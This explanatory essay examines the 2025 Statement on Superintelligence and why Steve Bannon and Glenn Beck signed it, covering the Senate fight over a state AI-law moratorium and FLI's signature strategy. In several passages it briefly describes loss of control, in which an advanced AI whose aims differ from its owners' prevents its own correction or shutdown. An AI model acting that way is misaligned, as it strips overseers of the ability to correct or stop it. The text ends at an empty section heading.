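# Nationalist Commentators and the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

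## What did the statement ask for, and who on the right signed it?

The Statement on Superintelligence is a thirty-word public appeal against building AI that would far surpass human beings. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit, published it on 22 October 2025. Its first signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, and Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, two of the best-known broadcasters on the American right. Bannon ran the last months of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, was White House chief strategist until August 2017, and hosts *War Room*, a political show on which he regularly urges listeners to call their senators. Beck, a former Fox News host, founded the company that became Blaze Media and has a national radio programme. Both men support Trump, but they endorsed a policy that his advisers rejected. His White House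 wanted American companies to develop AI fast and under few rules.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* consists of a preamble and one sentence. The sentence calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which should remain in place until two conditions hold. One is a "broad scientific consensus" that the work "will be done safely and controllably". The other is "strong public buy-in".

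The ban would lift only if both conditions were met, so it would stay if most citizens opposed a design that every expert judged safe, or if the public were keen but experts were doubtful. The public condition is unusual. Safety rules for aircraft or medicines normally leave the verdict to specialists, but the signers would let ordinary people veto a machine that specialists had approved. For a commentator whose politics start from the complaint that elites decide too much, that clause may have mattered as much as anything in the text about safety.

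The statement does not specify a law, treaty or enforcing body, a measure of consensus, or a threshold (of computing power, say) at which ordinary AI research becomes an attempt at superintelligence. FLI issued the press release for the launch, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025; the later year is that of the copy now on its website. In the release, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the statement, says the proposal is not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a demand for adequate safety measures on a technology whose own developers think it might kill everyone. That is a mild reading of "prohibition", though the two conditions give it some support.

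According to the preamble, AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity", but many leading companies also intend to build superintelligence within the coming decade. The worries that follow are that people will become economically obsolete and powerless, that they will lose freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, that national security will suffer, and that humanity might die out. With such a long list, a trade unionist, a civil libertarian, a pastor and an admiral can each sign for their own reasons without accepting the others'.

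The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". That means outperforming even the best specialist in each field, so a program that is superhuman at only one task, such as a chess engine, does not qualify. FLI has not always used this wording. Hardin says "most cognitive tasks" in the press release, and TIME reported that the organisers meant a system able to surpass people on all useful tasks. The difference between "most" and "essentially all" would matter to a regulator, but the signers could overlook it because they were endorsing a direction, not drafting a statute.

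Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off an AI system. When ordinary software misbehaves, its owner can rewrite it or shut it down. The fear is that this would fail against a system better than its owners at predicting what they will do, persuading people and breaking into computers. If training had left it with aims that differ from theirs, a shutdown would interfere with those aims, and the system could prevent one without any malice. Hardin writes that leading experts expect such systems in less than ten years and do not know how to control them. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, told TIME that once superintelligence exists, "the machines are going to be in charge", and that nobody knows whether that would go well.

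### FLI and the letters of 2023

FLI's president, Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded it in 2014 with Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and three others. It works against large-scale dangers from technology, including nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but most of its public campaigning is about AI. On the day of the launch, the Reuters reporter Dastin noted in *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* that Elon Musk and the investor Jaan Tallinn had given FLI early support. By 2025, however, Musk owned an AI company and had become the most famous member of the camp that Bannon was fighting.

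The statement had two forerunners, both from 2023. In March, FLI published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter warned of the "loss of control of our civilization" and objected to leaving such choices to "unelected tech leaders", a phrase that would have fit in on *War Room*. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk, but no major company paused. Two months later the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed it, though it did not commit them to any specific action. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz refused to sign the pause letter but signed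 both the extinction sentence and the 2025 statement. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he places the new text between the older two. It is more prescriptive than the extinction sentence, but unlike the pause letter it sets no time limit and leaves ordinary AI work alone. On Mowshowitz's reading, it would stop nothing until a company was about to build something that might plausibly be a superintelligence.

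The company heads who had signed in 2023 did not sign the 2025 statement. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* points out that FLI still posted remarks by Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Musk and others on the statement's website, as comments from non-signatories. The new signatories included part of the American right. An earlier quarrel inside Trump's coalition helps explain why they were willing to sign.

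### The quarrel before October 2025

The populist right is the part of the American right that sets ordinary citizens and the nation against elites, including large technology companies. The tech right consists of investors, founders and officials allied with Trump who want AI developed fast and lightly regulated. According to RealClearBooks' *The First Tech Right* (2025), the writer Richard Hanania seems to have coined the term "tech right" in 2023 for Silicon Valley figures who were moving rightward, above all Musk, the investor David Sacks and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Sacks later became Trump's White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

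The American Conservative's *MAGA Must Resolve Tech vs. Populist Tensions*, an essay from the first months of Trump's second term, describes the two camps from the inside. (MAGA, short for "Make America Great Again", is the usual name for Trump's movement.) The populists are the coalition's loyal base, mostly working-class white voters who turned to Trump against globalisation and mass immigration, with Bannon as perhaps their most prominent leader. The technologists are newer allies who mainly want to build things without interference and will stay as long as the alliance benefits them. The essay predicts a rupture over visas for skilled foreign workers. It presents artificial intelligence mainly as something the populists would need, since replacing the federal bureaucracy "will require large language models". Vice President J. D. Vance was similarly hopeful. At a March 2025 summit sponsored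 by Andreessen's firm, he claimed to be "a proud member" of both groups, in words that Mead quotes, and said it was wrong to think that they must collide.

They clashed within months over a clause in a budget bill. In 2024 Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, had proposed a moratorium on state AI laws. This was a form of preemption, federal action that blocks or overrides state laws. Supporters argued that companies could not sensibly obey fifty different rulebooks and that Congress needed time to write a single one. House Republicans put a ten-year version into the One Big Beautiful Bill, the package of tax cuts and spending that the White House wanted finished by 4 July 2025. They added it so quietly that Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman from Georgia and then a fierce Trump loyalist, admitted on 3 June that she had voted for the bill without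 knowing the clause was there.

*Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) describes the moratorium on state AI laws as the top priority of large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta, and says Sacks and his White House colleague Michael Kratsios supported it. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort in the Senate. The Republican senators Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson opposed it, as did the Heritage Foundation and seventeen Republican governors. *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban on State AI Laws* (Associated Press, 2025) traces much of the hostility to many conservatives' belief that social media companies had stifled their speech during the pandemic and around elections, which left them seeing no reason to do the same industry a favour.

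By the last weekend of June the matter looked settled. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, until then the clause's sharpest Republican critic, had agreed to a compromise with Cruz that cut the ban to five years and exempted some child safety laws. States that broke it would lose access to a $500 million fund for AI development. *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Nguyen's reconstruction for The Verge, follows Monday 30 June almost hour by hour. At eight in the morning Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer and activist close to Trump, called Bannon and asked for the first hour of *War Room*, because he thought the compromise was worse than the original. The two spent the day on air attacking what they called "AI amnesty". Off air, Bannon offered Blackburn his audience's support if she walked away, and Davis urged Trump's staff to keep the president silent. Around six in the evening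 Bannon announced that Blackburn had changed sides. She confirmed it at eight, and by nine she had filed an amendment with the Democrat Maria Cantwell to strike the whole clause. Lobbyists for the moratorium hoped Trump would say something to hold the Republicans together, but he didn't, and at about four in the morning the Senate voted 99 to 1 for the amendment. Cruz voted to delete the provision he had written, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against the amendment.

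Bannon's role in this is less certain than he makes it sound. Republican aides, conservative lobbyists and Jason Van Beek, FLI's chief of government affairs, gave Nguyen the same account he did. But the figure of 9,000 contacts with senators from 3,000 listeners comes from Davis, and a spokesperson for Blackburn denied that Bannon had talked her out of the deal. The Associated Press describes weeks of pressure from governors, state legislators and child safety groups before *War Room* took up the cause that Monday. The contest was also closer than the final margin suggests. With Blackburn, Hawley and Paul siding with the Democrats, the Senate was split about evenly, and Susan Collins of Maine tipped it. Most of the other Republicans gave in at the end, once the clause was lost and Trump had offered them no political cover. Bannon and Davis probably changed a few votes when the outcome depended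 on only a few.

Superintelligence hardly came up in the debate over the moratorium. Dissenting Republicans talked about deepfake videos, lost jobs and states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Cantwell talked about robocalls and driverless cars in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Davis complained to Nguyen about copyright, children and censorship. Greene came closest when she said that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. Someone could oppose the moratorium on all of these grounds and still think superintelligence is a fantasy. On July 1 the populists gained a common enemy and learned that they could beat him, even with most of the White House's technology staff on the other side.

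The dispute intensified afterwards. *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Woolf's article for Transformer, reports that in late August a group including Meta, the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman pledged $200 million to political committees that would campaign against politicians sceptical of AI. Transformer is a news site whose publisher receives money from FLI. At the National Conservatism Conference in September, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, speaking on a panel, called on populists to wage a literal holy war against AI developers. Hours later, after a technology executive gave a speech that put company founders on a level with the Founding Fathers, Miller told the executive that the AI industry was by and large globalist, secular and transhumanist. Woolf also found a religious objection that the July debate had mostly hidden. Brendan Steinhauser,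 a Republican campaign strategist who runs a group called the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that the central issue for many on the right was "man's place in the cosmos": God made human beings in his image, and nothing should supersede them. This objection applies directly to superintelligence, unlike the one about copyright.

### The names from the right

FLI named Bannon and Beck in the subtitle of its press release, as "leading media voices", immediately after Bengio and Hinton. Mowshowitz reports that they were listed sixth and seventh on the statement's front page, after three computer scientists and the businessmen Steve Wozniak and Richard Branson, and just before Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Bannon's reasons for signing had more to do with who controls the technology than Beck's did.

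The release names three more signers who belong to the right or work close to it. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical minister and the founder of a public relations firm, sat on Trump's evangelical advisory board during the first presidential campaign. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* names him among the most notable signers for that reason. In his comment for the release, Moore asks for powerful tools to cure diseases and rejects "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control" as dangerous, immoral and unnecessary.

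Walter Kim is president of the National Association of Evangelicals, an umbrella body for dozens of Protestant denominations. His comment is milder than the statement he signed. He objects to a race toward superintelligence "without clear and morally informed parameters", and someone could hold that view and still accept a slower, better regulated race. Treating the signers as a bloc can obscure this difference.

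Mark Beall, another signatory, was concerned about AI before the summer of 2025. The Center for AI Safety lists him as a former director of AI strategy and policy at the Department of Defense and as a signatory of its 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction risk. By 2025 he ran government affairs at the AI Policy Network, a lobbying group that describes itself as bipartisan. His comment nevertheless used religious-sounding language, calling superintelligence "the ultimate expression of human hubris", which suited a campaigner whose work was to talk to Republicans.

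Beyond these five, it is less clear which signatories belong to the right. In its newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, FLI counts seven former members of Congress from both parties, but the one on the front page, Joe Crowley of New York, is a Democrat. Nothing in Admiral Mike Mullen's record as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama marks him as a conservative, though he is sometimes cited as one of the list's conservatives.

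Of the five, only Bannon is a nationalist in the full sense. His nationalism is primarily economic. He wants trade, immigration and industry arranged for the benefit of American workers, and he has no special attachment to free markets. "I am not a conservative," he told a student conference at Harvard in 2025. The American Conservative also quotes his complaint that the men he calls technofeudalists see America as an idea, while to him "it's a country with a border and a group of citizens". The statement appeals to humanity in general, which makes him an odd signatory, and he is the clearest case of someone who came to it through concern for his own country.

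Beck comes from a different tradition than Bannon. He made his name in the Tea Party years by defending the Constitution, limited government and individual liberty against what he saw as progressive overreach, and he opposed Trump in 2016 partly because he doubted that Trump shared those principles. He has since become a supporter and talks about borders and globalist elites as the movement does, so "nationalist" is not an absurd label for his audience, but it misleads about his thinking. His signature is in some ways more surprising than Bannon's, because a constitutional conservative ought to be wary of any new federal power to forbid research, while Bannon would grant that power without much regret if it were aimed at the right people.

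Neither pastor fits the label "nationalist commentator." Moore is personally close to Trump, but he makes a moral argument about machines that doesn't depend on any particular country. Kim's association has lobbied for years on behalf of refugees and for a path to legal status for immigrants, which puts him at odds with Bannon on immigration, the issue Bannon cares about most. Beall's background is in national security. The label is therefore a poor description of the right-wing signers as a group, though it is fair for the two broadcasters, Bannon and, with some reservation, Beck.

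FLI's release and newsletter do not mention Hawley, Greene, Blackburn or Davis, some of the hardest fighters in the summer. They also omit Tucker Carlson, whom Woolf names alongside Bannon and Greene as a leader of the nationalist populists. Any of them may still have signed, because tens of thousands of people did and FLI promoted only a few dozen, though it was eager for famous conservatives and would very likely have publicised a senator's signature. Elected Republicans also had more to lose than broadcasters. Signing meant openly disagreeing with a president who could end their careers, as Tillis had found out that same weekend in June over another part of the budget bill. The only sitting member of Congress whom Mowshowitz quotes as a signer is Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat.

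### How FLI gathered the signatures

The Future of Life Institute's own index of open letters dates the statement 22 September 2025, a month before its public launch. One person who helped circulate the text later described doing so in secret, and had the impression that FLI had secured several major names before it approached anyone less known. Petitions don't usually grow this way, but famous people who are asked to sign something controversial will want to know who else has signed, so it helps to have a first list that includes Hinton, Wozniak and an admiral. The organisers had therefore arranged the mixture of left and right on the first day, and it is weak evidence of how widely the view had spread among conservatives on its own.

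TIME reports that FLI kept the statement minimal to attract a diverse set of signers, although Aguirre believes that real change will take regulation. In a longer statement, FLI would have had to choose between, for instance, a federal agency and an international treaty, and Bannon and Rice would probably have disagreed about which was better.

In a report that CBS News ran under the headline *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now*, the Associated Press counted Bannon and Beck among the surprises on the list and explained their inclusion as an attempt by FLI to appeal to Trump's movement while his White House staff worked to reduce limits on AI. This is the reporters' interpretation, but FLI's conduct in the preceding months is consistent with it. In May 2025, Moore and another pastor, Samuel Rodriguez, led a group of Christian leaders in a letter that asked Trump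 to develop AI responsibly. FLI representatives passed the letter to journalists, according to TIME's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, and FLI keeps the text on its website as part of *Christianity in the Age of AI*. The signers write "with Admiration", offer to help "make America great", and do not ask for any prohibition. Within five months, Moore was calling superintelligence immoral.

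There is less evidence of how Bannon came to sign. Van Beek's praise in July shows that FLI's lobbyists followed *War Room* closely and admired what it had done to the moratorium, but not who approached whom. When Reuters asked Bannon and Beck about their signatures on 22 October, neither immediately replied, and Dastin attributed the news to the organisers. FLI's rules offer some reassurance that the signatures are genuine, because they allow a signature to be marked as verified only after direct contact with the person or a public declaration by them.

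Tegmark and Aguirre gave several reasons for wanting such a broad list of signatories. According to the preamble, the statement aims to create "common knowledge" of the opposition to a rush toward superintelligence, which means that everyone knows about the opposition and knows that the others know too. The second condition matters most. Suppose a Republican official and a Democratic one both privately think superintelligence is too dangerous to build. As long as each believes that he is alone, or that only the other party's people agree, both keep quiet, and each takes the other's silence as confirmation. Public signatures can correct this mistake if each official sees one from somebody he considers to be on his own side, whereas a private poll of the two would not, because neither would learn the result. Aguirre told TIME that "the beliefs are already there" and that what was lacking was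 "people feeling free to state their beliefs out loud".

On this account, the breadth of the signers gave the statement something that more signatures alone could not. Bannon's signature showed *War Room* listeners that a person could be worried and still belong to the movement. Another thousand computer scientists would have shown them only that computer scientists were worried, which anyone following the issue had known since 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signers the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The center is a fellow campaigner and hardly neutral, but the 2023 lists contain no pairing comparable to Bannon and Rice.

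Tegmark told the Associated Press that the dispute had until then been "the nerds versus the nerds", and that the criticism had now gone mainstream. He had also written to the heads of all the major American AI developers, without expecting them to sign. He thought each felt an irresistible pressure to keep going so as not to fall behind the others, and an appeal to their consciences could not remove it. He wanted to stigmatise the race "to the point where the U.S. government just steps in". Nobel laureates had little influence over the Trump administration, but two broadcasters with large audiences of Trump voters had at least some.

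## Why did Steve Bannon sign?

Bannon publicised the statement on his show, *War Room*, the day it came out. The episode of 22 October 2025, titled "Revolt of the Luddites", opened with clips of technology executives and featured Tegmark and Joe Allen, the programme's editor for technology and transhumanism, as guests. The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. People have used the name as an insult ever since, but *War Room* used it as a compliment.

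He also talked about AI at length in two interviews, one nineteen days before the launch and one about two months after it. The statement was not yet public during the first, and the second was about AI in politics generally, so his reasons for signing must partly be inferred, but he repeats himself enough that this is not hard. He thinks a handful of unaccountable men are trying to remake the human species for their own benefit, and that nobody will be able to undo it. He is less concerned about a machine escaping its makers than the text he signed would suggest.

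### The men building it

In June 2025, according to Salon (2025), Bannon told his listeners that Musk, Altman and Amodei were among "the four horsemen of the apocalypse". He said that AI would bring the most radical change in human history and that the most irresponsible people imaginable were in charge of it. He said they wanted money, power and eternal life, the last because they did not believe in the tenets of the "Judeo-Christian West". "It must be stopped," he said, at least four months before FLI published a statement calling for a halt.

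Of these motives, money is the easiest to believe. Jon Stokes, a technology writer who now runs engineering at an AI start-up, interviewed Bannon in December 2025 for Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion*. Stokes disagrees with Bannon about a good deal but also suspects that money is a motive. He points out that when Amodei predicts that AI will take over most work, he is also telling Anthropic's investors that their potential market is the entire world's labour. The evidence that eternal life is a motive is weaker. In Becker's *Steve Bannon*, an interview recorded on 3 October 2025, Bannon claims that "all of them" focus on it when you talk to them in person. He names nobody, and "all" is surely an exaggeration.

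Even if Bannon is right about the developers' motives, those motives don't show that the technology is dangerous. A superintelligence that nobody can control would be just as lethal if a charity built it. The motives do give some reason to doubt developers who promise to stop in time, since a company that expects a fortune for finishing first has an incentive to overlook warning signs.

The same suspicion damages Bannon's own evidence. Much of his urgency comes from the executives, who he said in June were the ones calling this the "Big Bang" of artificial intelligence. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Salon that many of the industry's warnings are in effect marketing, because talk of superintelligence helps companies raise money and gain status. If the executives are talking to attract investors, Bannon can't treat their forecasts as admissions.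 He would do better to rely on Hinton and Bengio, who signed the same statement and had no such product to sell. Acemoglu did not think all the warnings were hype. He had once expected machines to match human intelligence within sixty years, and by June 2025 he thought it might happen sooner.

Bannon's comments on the stock market show a similar tension. He told Becker that the share prices of companies like Nvidia and Tesla were partly "AI fantasy", a bubble as bad as Pets.com, the online pet shop that became a byword for the dot-com crash. A minute later he said that AI was "literally out of control". These could both be true, since the internet carried on after the dot-com crash ruined many investors. But a crash on that scale would cut off the money that pays for the research he fears, so he ought to see it as at least partly good news. He was still angry on 6 November, two weeks after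 signing, when he complained that "this is what we made the bet on for the economy", in a clip that the liberal watchdog Media Matters published as *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector as "boy geniuses"*. He said that outside a narrow area of technology, the people running it were "completely and totally incompetent".

In that clip, Bannon describes the people as "out of control". On 3 October he said this of the technology, but immediately explained that he meant three or four companies were driving it "with no guardrails at all". Both times he was complaining that no law or public authority restrains the companies. That complaint would still apply if AI systems always obeyed their owners perfectly. It might even be stronger, because perfectly obedient machines would give those owners more power than anyone has had before.

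His usual remedy for that kind of power is to break up the companies. He calls himself and his movement "neo-Brandeisians", after Louis Brandeis, the Supreme Court justice who thought great concentrations of private wealth endangered self-government. He explained the quarrel to Becker through two speeches from January 2017. Bannon says that Xi Jinping, speaking at Davos, proposed a world of trading networks centred on China, in which nation-states would no longer matter much. Trump's first inaugural address, which Bannon helped to write, was the nationalist reply. Bannon puts the technology companies' founders on Xi's side. He says they don't accept the constraints of the nation-state and believe in networks "of which they're the railhead".

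Concern about concentrated power makes AI a nationalist cause for Bannon, but it doesn't lead directly to supporting FLI's call to prohibit superintelligence. Breaking up the largest developers could leave a dozen companies racing toward superintelligence instead of four, while a prohibition would stop all of them but leave their existing monopolies intact. Someone who cared only about concentrated power would have reason to prefer antitrust law and would worry about who enforced the ban. Bannon must therefore have also objected to superintelligence itself.

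### From fringe to normal

Part of that objection is to transhumanism. In an interview that Blaze Media reported, Allen defined it as the quest "to use science and technology to go beyond the human". His book *Dark Aeon*, quoted in Academy of Ideas' *The Darkside of AI* (2025), calls it "the great merger of humankind" with the machine. Bannon complains that transhumanism has few believers but is now taken for ordinary technical progress because those believers own the companies.

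Bannon described to Becker how human enhancement could spread to everyone. He said that artificial intelligence, robotics, quantum computing, advanced chips and biotechnology together lead to "the singularity", after which people would be "Homo sapiens 1.5 or 2.0". The first effects would look harmless. Some parents would pay to enhance their children so that they could get into Harvard. Other parents would then have to do the same or watch their own children fall behind. People who refused because they wanted to remain in God's image would be "at a distinct disadvantage", even though nobody had forced them to do anything. Doping in sport works in much the same way, since one athlete's free choice to take a drug puts those who stay clean at a disadvantage.

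This is quite a good argument about enhancement, and secular critics of genetic selection make it too, but it has less to do with superintelligence. The mathematician Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 paper did much to popularise the idea of a singularity, was writing about creating "entities with greater than human intelligence". He expected the means of building such a machine to exist by 2030, and a cascade of further progress to follow. Bannon uses "singularity" to mean a change in people. Either change could happen without the other. Machines might far surpass human beings who had not altered themselves, or gene editing might transform the species with only modest help from computers.

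FLI's statement covers only superintelligence, so even if it became law and held for a century, a clinic could still sell edited embryos and a company could still put chips in people's brains. The statement therefore does less against transhumanism than Bannon wants. The ban would stop the technology he puts first on his list and perhaps slow the other four, which may have been enough for him. This part of his case also does not depend on AI escaping human control, since the parents in his example fully control what they buy.

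### Irreversibility and consent

Most of Bannon's politics consists of demands to reverse something, usually globalisation, but he thinks AI can't be reversed the way a country can repeal a bad tax or cancel a trade deal. "There are certain things you can unwind," he told Stokes in the Blaze Media interview. "You can't unwind this." As evidence, he described a technology executive who predicted that AI would make all the decisions within ten years, and then added, "Let's just hope it's good AI."

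Of all Bannon's arguments, this one depends most on loss of control. People can in principle go back to living without an AI system, however expensive that would be, unless the system can prevent them from correcting it or switching it off. The scientists on FLI's list describe this danger, and here Bannon comes closest to their view.

A weaker version doesn't require a disobedient machine. Suppose banks, hospitals and armies hand over one decision after another to systems that always do as they are told. After a generation, few people would remember how to do the work, and any institution that went back to human judgment would lose to those that had not. The off switch would still work, but nobody would use it because the harm would be too great. The executive's prediction fits this version at least as well as the stronger one. It's a real worry, though "can't" now means something more like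 "won't", and societies have sometimes abandoned technologies they depended on.

Either version favours waiting, because a government can lift an unnecessary ban but can't recall a superintelligence it regrets. In the meantime, though, people would die of diseases that such a machine might have cured, and lifting the ban later would not bring them back. Bannon doesn't discuss this in either interview. His argument requires the worst result of building to be far worse than the worst result of waiting. He presumably believes it is, since he is talking about the end of humanity as it now exists.

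Stokes does not believe in superintelligence and objects that the danger may be imaginary. He also argues that nobody can know how near it is, least of all AI specialists, because they measure their progress by benchmarks that other fields would consider dysfunctional. But Bannon's argument does not depend on the timing, because if the step is irreversible, it matters little whether it comes in three years or thirty, so long as the public gets to decide first.

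Bannon is more comfortable arguing about consent. He told Stokes that the fundamental question was whether the "tech bros" or the American people control the country. Allen made the same complaint at a debate in Dallas in September 2026, and Semafor's *AI loses a Dallas debate* reports that he dominated it. He said that people like him were subject to the decisions of billionaires, "and we were not consulted", and that those who objected were called "reactionary rubes". He proposed a remedy that is unusual for the American right, even as a joke, which was intervention by "big daddy gummint".

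FLI's statement includes the public veto Bannon asks for, but doesn't specify which public would hold it. Bannon means the American public, but the scientists who signed with him may not.

One objection to Bannon's argument from consent is that nobody voted for electricity or the internet either. Inventors generally don't ask permission, and requiring them to would have prevented a lot of useful things. Stokes points to another sort of consent when he disputes the claim that AI companies are forcing an unwanted product on everyone. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, he says, and the servers his own company relies on are always overloaded. But somebody who asks a chatbot to draft an email has not agreed to be governed by its successors. The comparison with electricity also works only if people could later regulate or reject the new technology, as they did with electricity, and Bannon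 says they could not. His argument is a complaint about democracy even without that claim of irreversibility, but the claim is what makes it urgent.

### Joe Allen and the religious objection

Allen had argued against transhumanism on *War Room* for years. The podcast Geopolitics & Empire, which had him as a guest around 2023, described him as *War Room*'s transhumanism editor. He studied religion through cognitive science and human evolution for his master's degree at Boston University, and has toured the world as an arena rigger. KRDO reports that he calls himself a "tech-Luddite", so the title of the October episode sounds like his. He had left the show by March 2026. Spitfire News, citing TIME, says he had talked to Bannon about transhumanism for five years, so those conversations must have started around the beginning of 2021, nearly two years before the release of ChatGPT.

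Allen's account suggests that Bannon had the deeper religious objection to transhumanism, and that Allen was the specialist who read the transhumanists' books and explained them to his host. Allen told Salon in June 2025 that Bannon did not mean the four horsemen literally. But when Bannon called transhumanism a blasphemy against the Holy Spirit, Allen thought he meant it "in a much more literal sense than I would take it myself". Allen also said that many traditional Christians, Jews and Muslims felt "enormous apprehension". He placed them between two ends of the right, with people like the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones, who take the singularity "entirely too seriously", at one end and ordinary conservatives who know or care nothing about it at the other.

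Bannon explained that objection to Stokes. He said that human beings are made in the image and likeness of God, and that the Holy Spirit gives them that likeness. "And now this is man doing it," he said. He objects to people taking over God's part in creation, whether by building a mind or by rebuilding the human body so that it does not die. He had told Becker that the pursuit of eternal life was "an exact mockery of God". Rachel Bovard, a conservative activist whom Stokes also interviewed, traces the error to the book of Genesis, where the serpent promises Eve that she will not die and that she and Adam will be "as gods".

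Bannon objects both to what a superintelligence would do and to making one at all. Stokes thinks that when Bannon says "we are summoning the demon", he means the same threat that atheists such as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky warn about, an alien intelligence that destroys humanity. That explains only Bannon's first objection. Yudkowsky would have no objection if somebody proved that the machine was safe, but Bannon would still consider it a sin to make, even if it were docile and cured cancer.

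Not every Christian will agree with Bannon. Stokes believes in supernatural evil but still compares this kind of talk to boys telling ghost stories around a campfire. A believer could reply that creating things is part of being in God's image, and that medicine has postponed death for centuries without anyone calling it blasphemy. Bannon would need to explain what separates healing from mockery, because the pursuit of immortality is a clear case of mockery but a drug that adds ten years to life is not.

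The religious argument also fits badly with the text he signed, because FLI's prohibition can be lifted. Neither scientific consensus nor public support could make a blasphemy acceptable. If Bannon means what he says, he should want a permanent ban and worry that the public might one day support building superintelligence. Perhaps he thinks it never will. He may also have reasoned, like many people who sign petitions, that a text calling for part of what he wants is better than none.

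### Was it really about Musk and Sacks?

A less flattering explanation is that Bannon signed to attack people he already opposed. He had enemies among the AI developers, including Musk. *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win* (Inskeep, 2025) reported that in January 2025 he was calling Musk "evil" in a quarrel mainly over H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled workers from abroad. By June he wanted Trump to nationalise Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Salon suggests that AI "may just be another front in the same power struggle".

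Bannon connects AI with H-1B visas. When he described to Becker what Wall Street was asking of the administration, he went from an "AI jobs apocalypse" to "the H-1B scam" in two sentences. As he sees it, employers use both to replace American workers, either with a program or with cheaper foreigners. His opposition to AI is therefore more a continuation of his economic nationalism than an excuse for a feud.

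*War Room* did go after Musk over AI. *Resist the Technocracy!*, an undated piece in Salvo, a Christian magazine that has published Allen, describes two broadcasts in which he and Bannon attacked Musk over his plans to build a robot workforce and put chips in people's brains. Allen called Musk a "Trojan Tesla" with an army of robots hiding inside.

The timing is evidence against rivalry with Musk as Bannon's main reason for signing. Bannon and Allen had been discussing transhumanism since about 2021, and Musk did not become powerful in Trump's coalition until the 2024 campaign. Bannon's horsemen also include Altman and Amodei, who compete with Musk, and a ban on superintelligence would hurt all three. A ban would also be a strange way to attack Musk in particular, since Musk had warned in 2014 that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon", a phrase Bannon adopted.

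Sacks is a more plausible target, since he was the official who represented the policy Bannon wanted to defeat. After the July vote against preemption, FLI's statement gave Bannon another chance to oppose the White House's technology advisers, this time alongside Nobel laureates. He continued to treat AI as a factional struggle. *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon* (Perrotta, 2026) reports that on 19 January 2026 a White House correspondent told *War Room* that four coalitions were competing for the president's attention. Three had united against the fourth, the accelerationists, who were led by Andreessen and want AI developed as fast as possible. But the case for Sacks as a motive rests on timing and on what Bannon stood to gain, so it explains why he might have been glad to sign in October 2025 but not why he was talking about the Holy Spirit.

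Bannon may also have signed to win votes. He told Becker that the power of the technology companies would be "such a fundamental issue in '26 and beyond", and by December he was telling Stokes that AI would dominate the midterm elections. Stokes says that Bannon tells any reporter who will listen that data centres are draining the country's aquifers, although by Stokes's figures they use about 0.2 percent of the fresh water that Americans consume. Repeating such a weak claim suggests that he is collecting grievances to make AI an election issue. But politicians often use bad arguments for things they sincerely want, and Stokes, who has no sympathy for Bannon's fears about superintelligence, concludes that the populists' "real aims are spiritual".

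The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* claims that conservatives are the ones being used. It accuses effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI, of inventing a grassroots campaign to infiltrate the right. Its main example is Humans First, a group that opposes the AI companies and that Allen helped to found. Allen is close to Bannon, and The Dossier treats his recruitment as the cleverest part of the operation. Whatever the truth about Humans First, this theory can't explain Bannon's views in October 2025. By then Allen had been promoting the same cause on *War Room* for almost five years, and Bannon had been listening to him all that time.

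Bannon's signature fits a view he held before the statement and kept after the publicity had passed. In June he wanted AI stopped, in early October he said it "has to be confronted", and in December he called it "the central issue of our time". His feuds with Musk and Sacks probably explain much of his venom and his choice of villains, but he would very likely have signed even if both men had left politics that summer.

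## Why did Glenn Beck sign?

Beck fears AI itself, whereas Bannon talks mostly about the men who own it. Since at least January 2018, Beck has told his radio audience that AI might escape human control and wipe out humanity, which is close to what the scientists on FLI's list believe. His signature is puzzling because he had also told that audience that regulating AI would only make the government stronger, and then he endorsed one of the most sweeping restrictions anyone has proposed.

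### From a book to a ban

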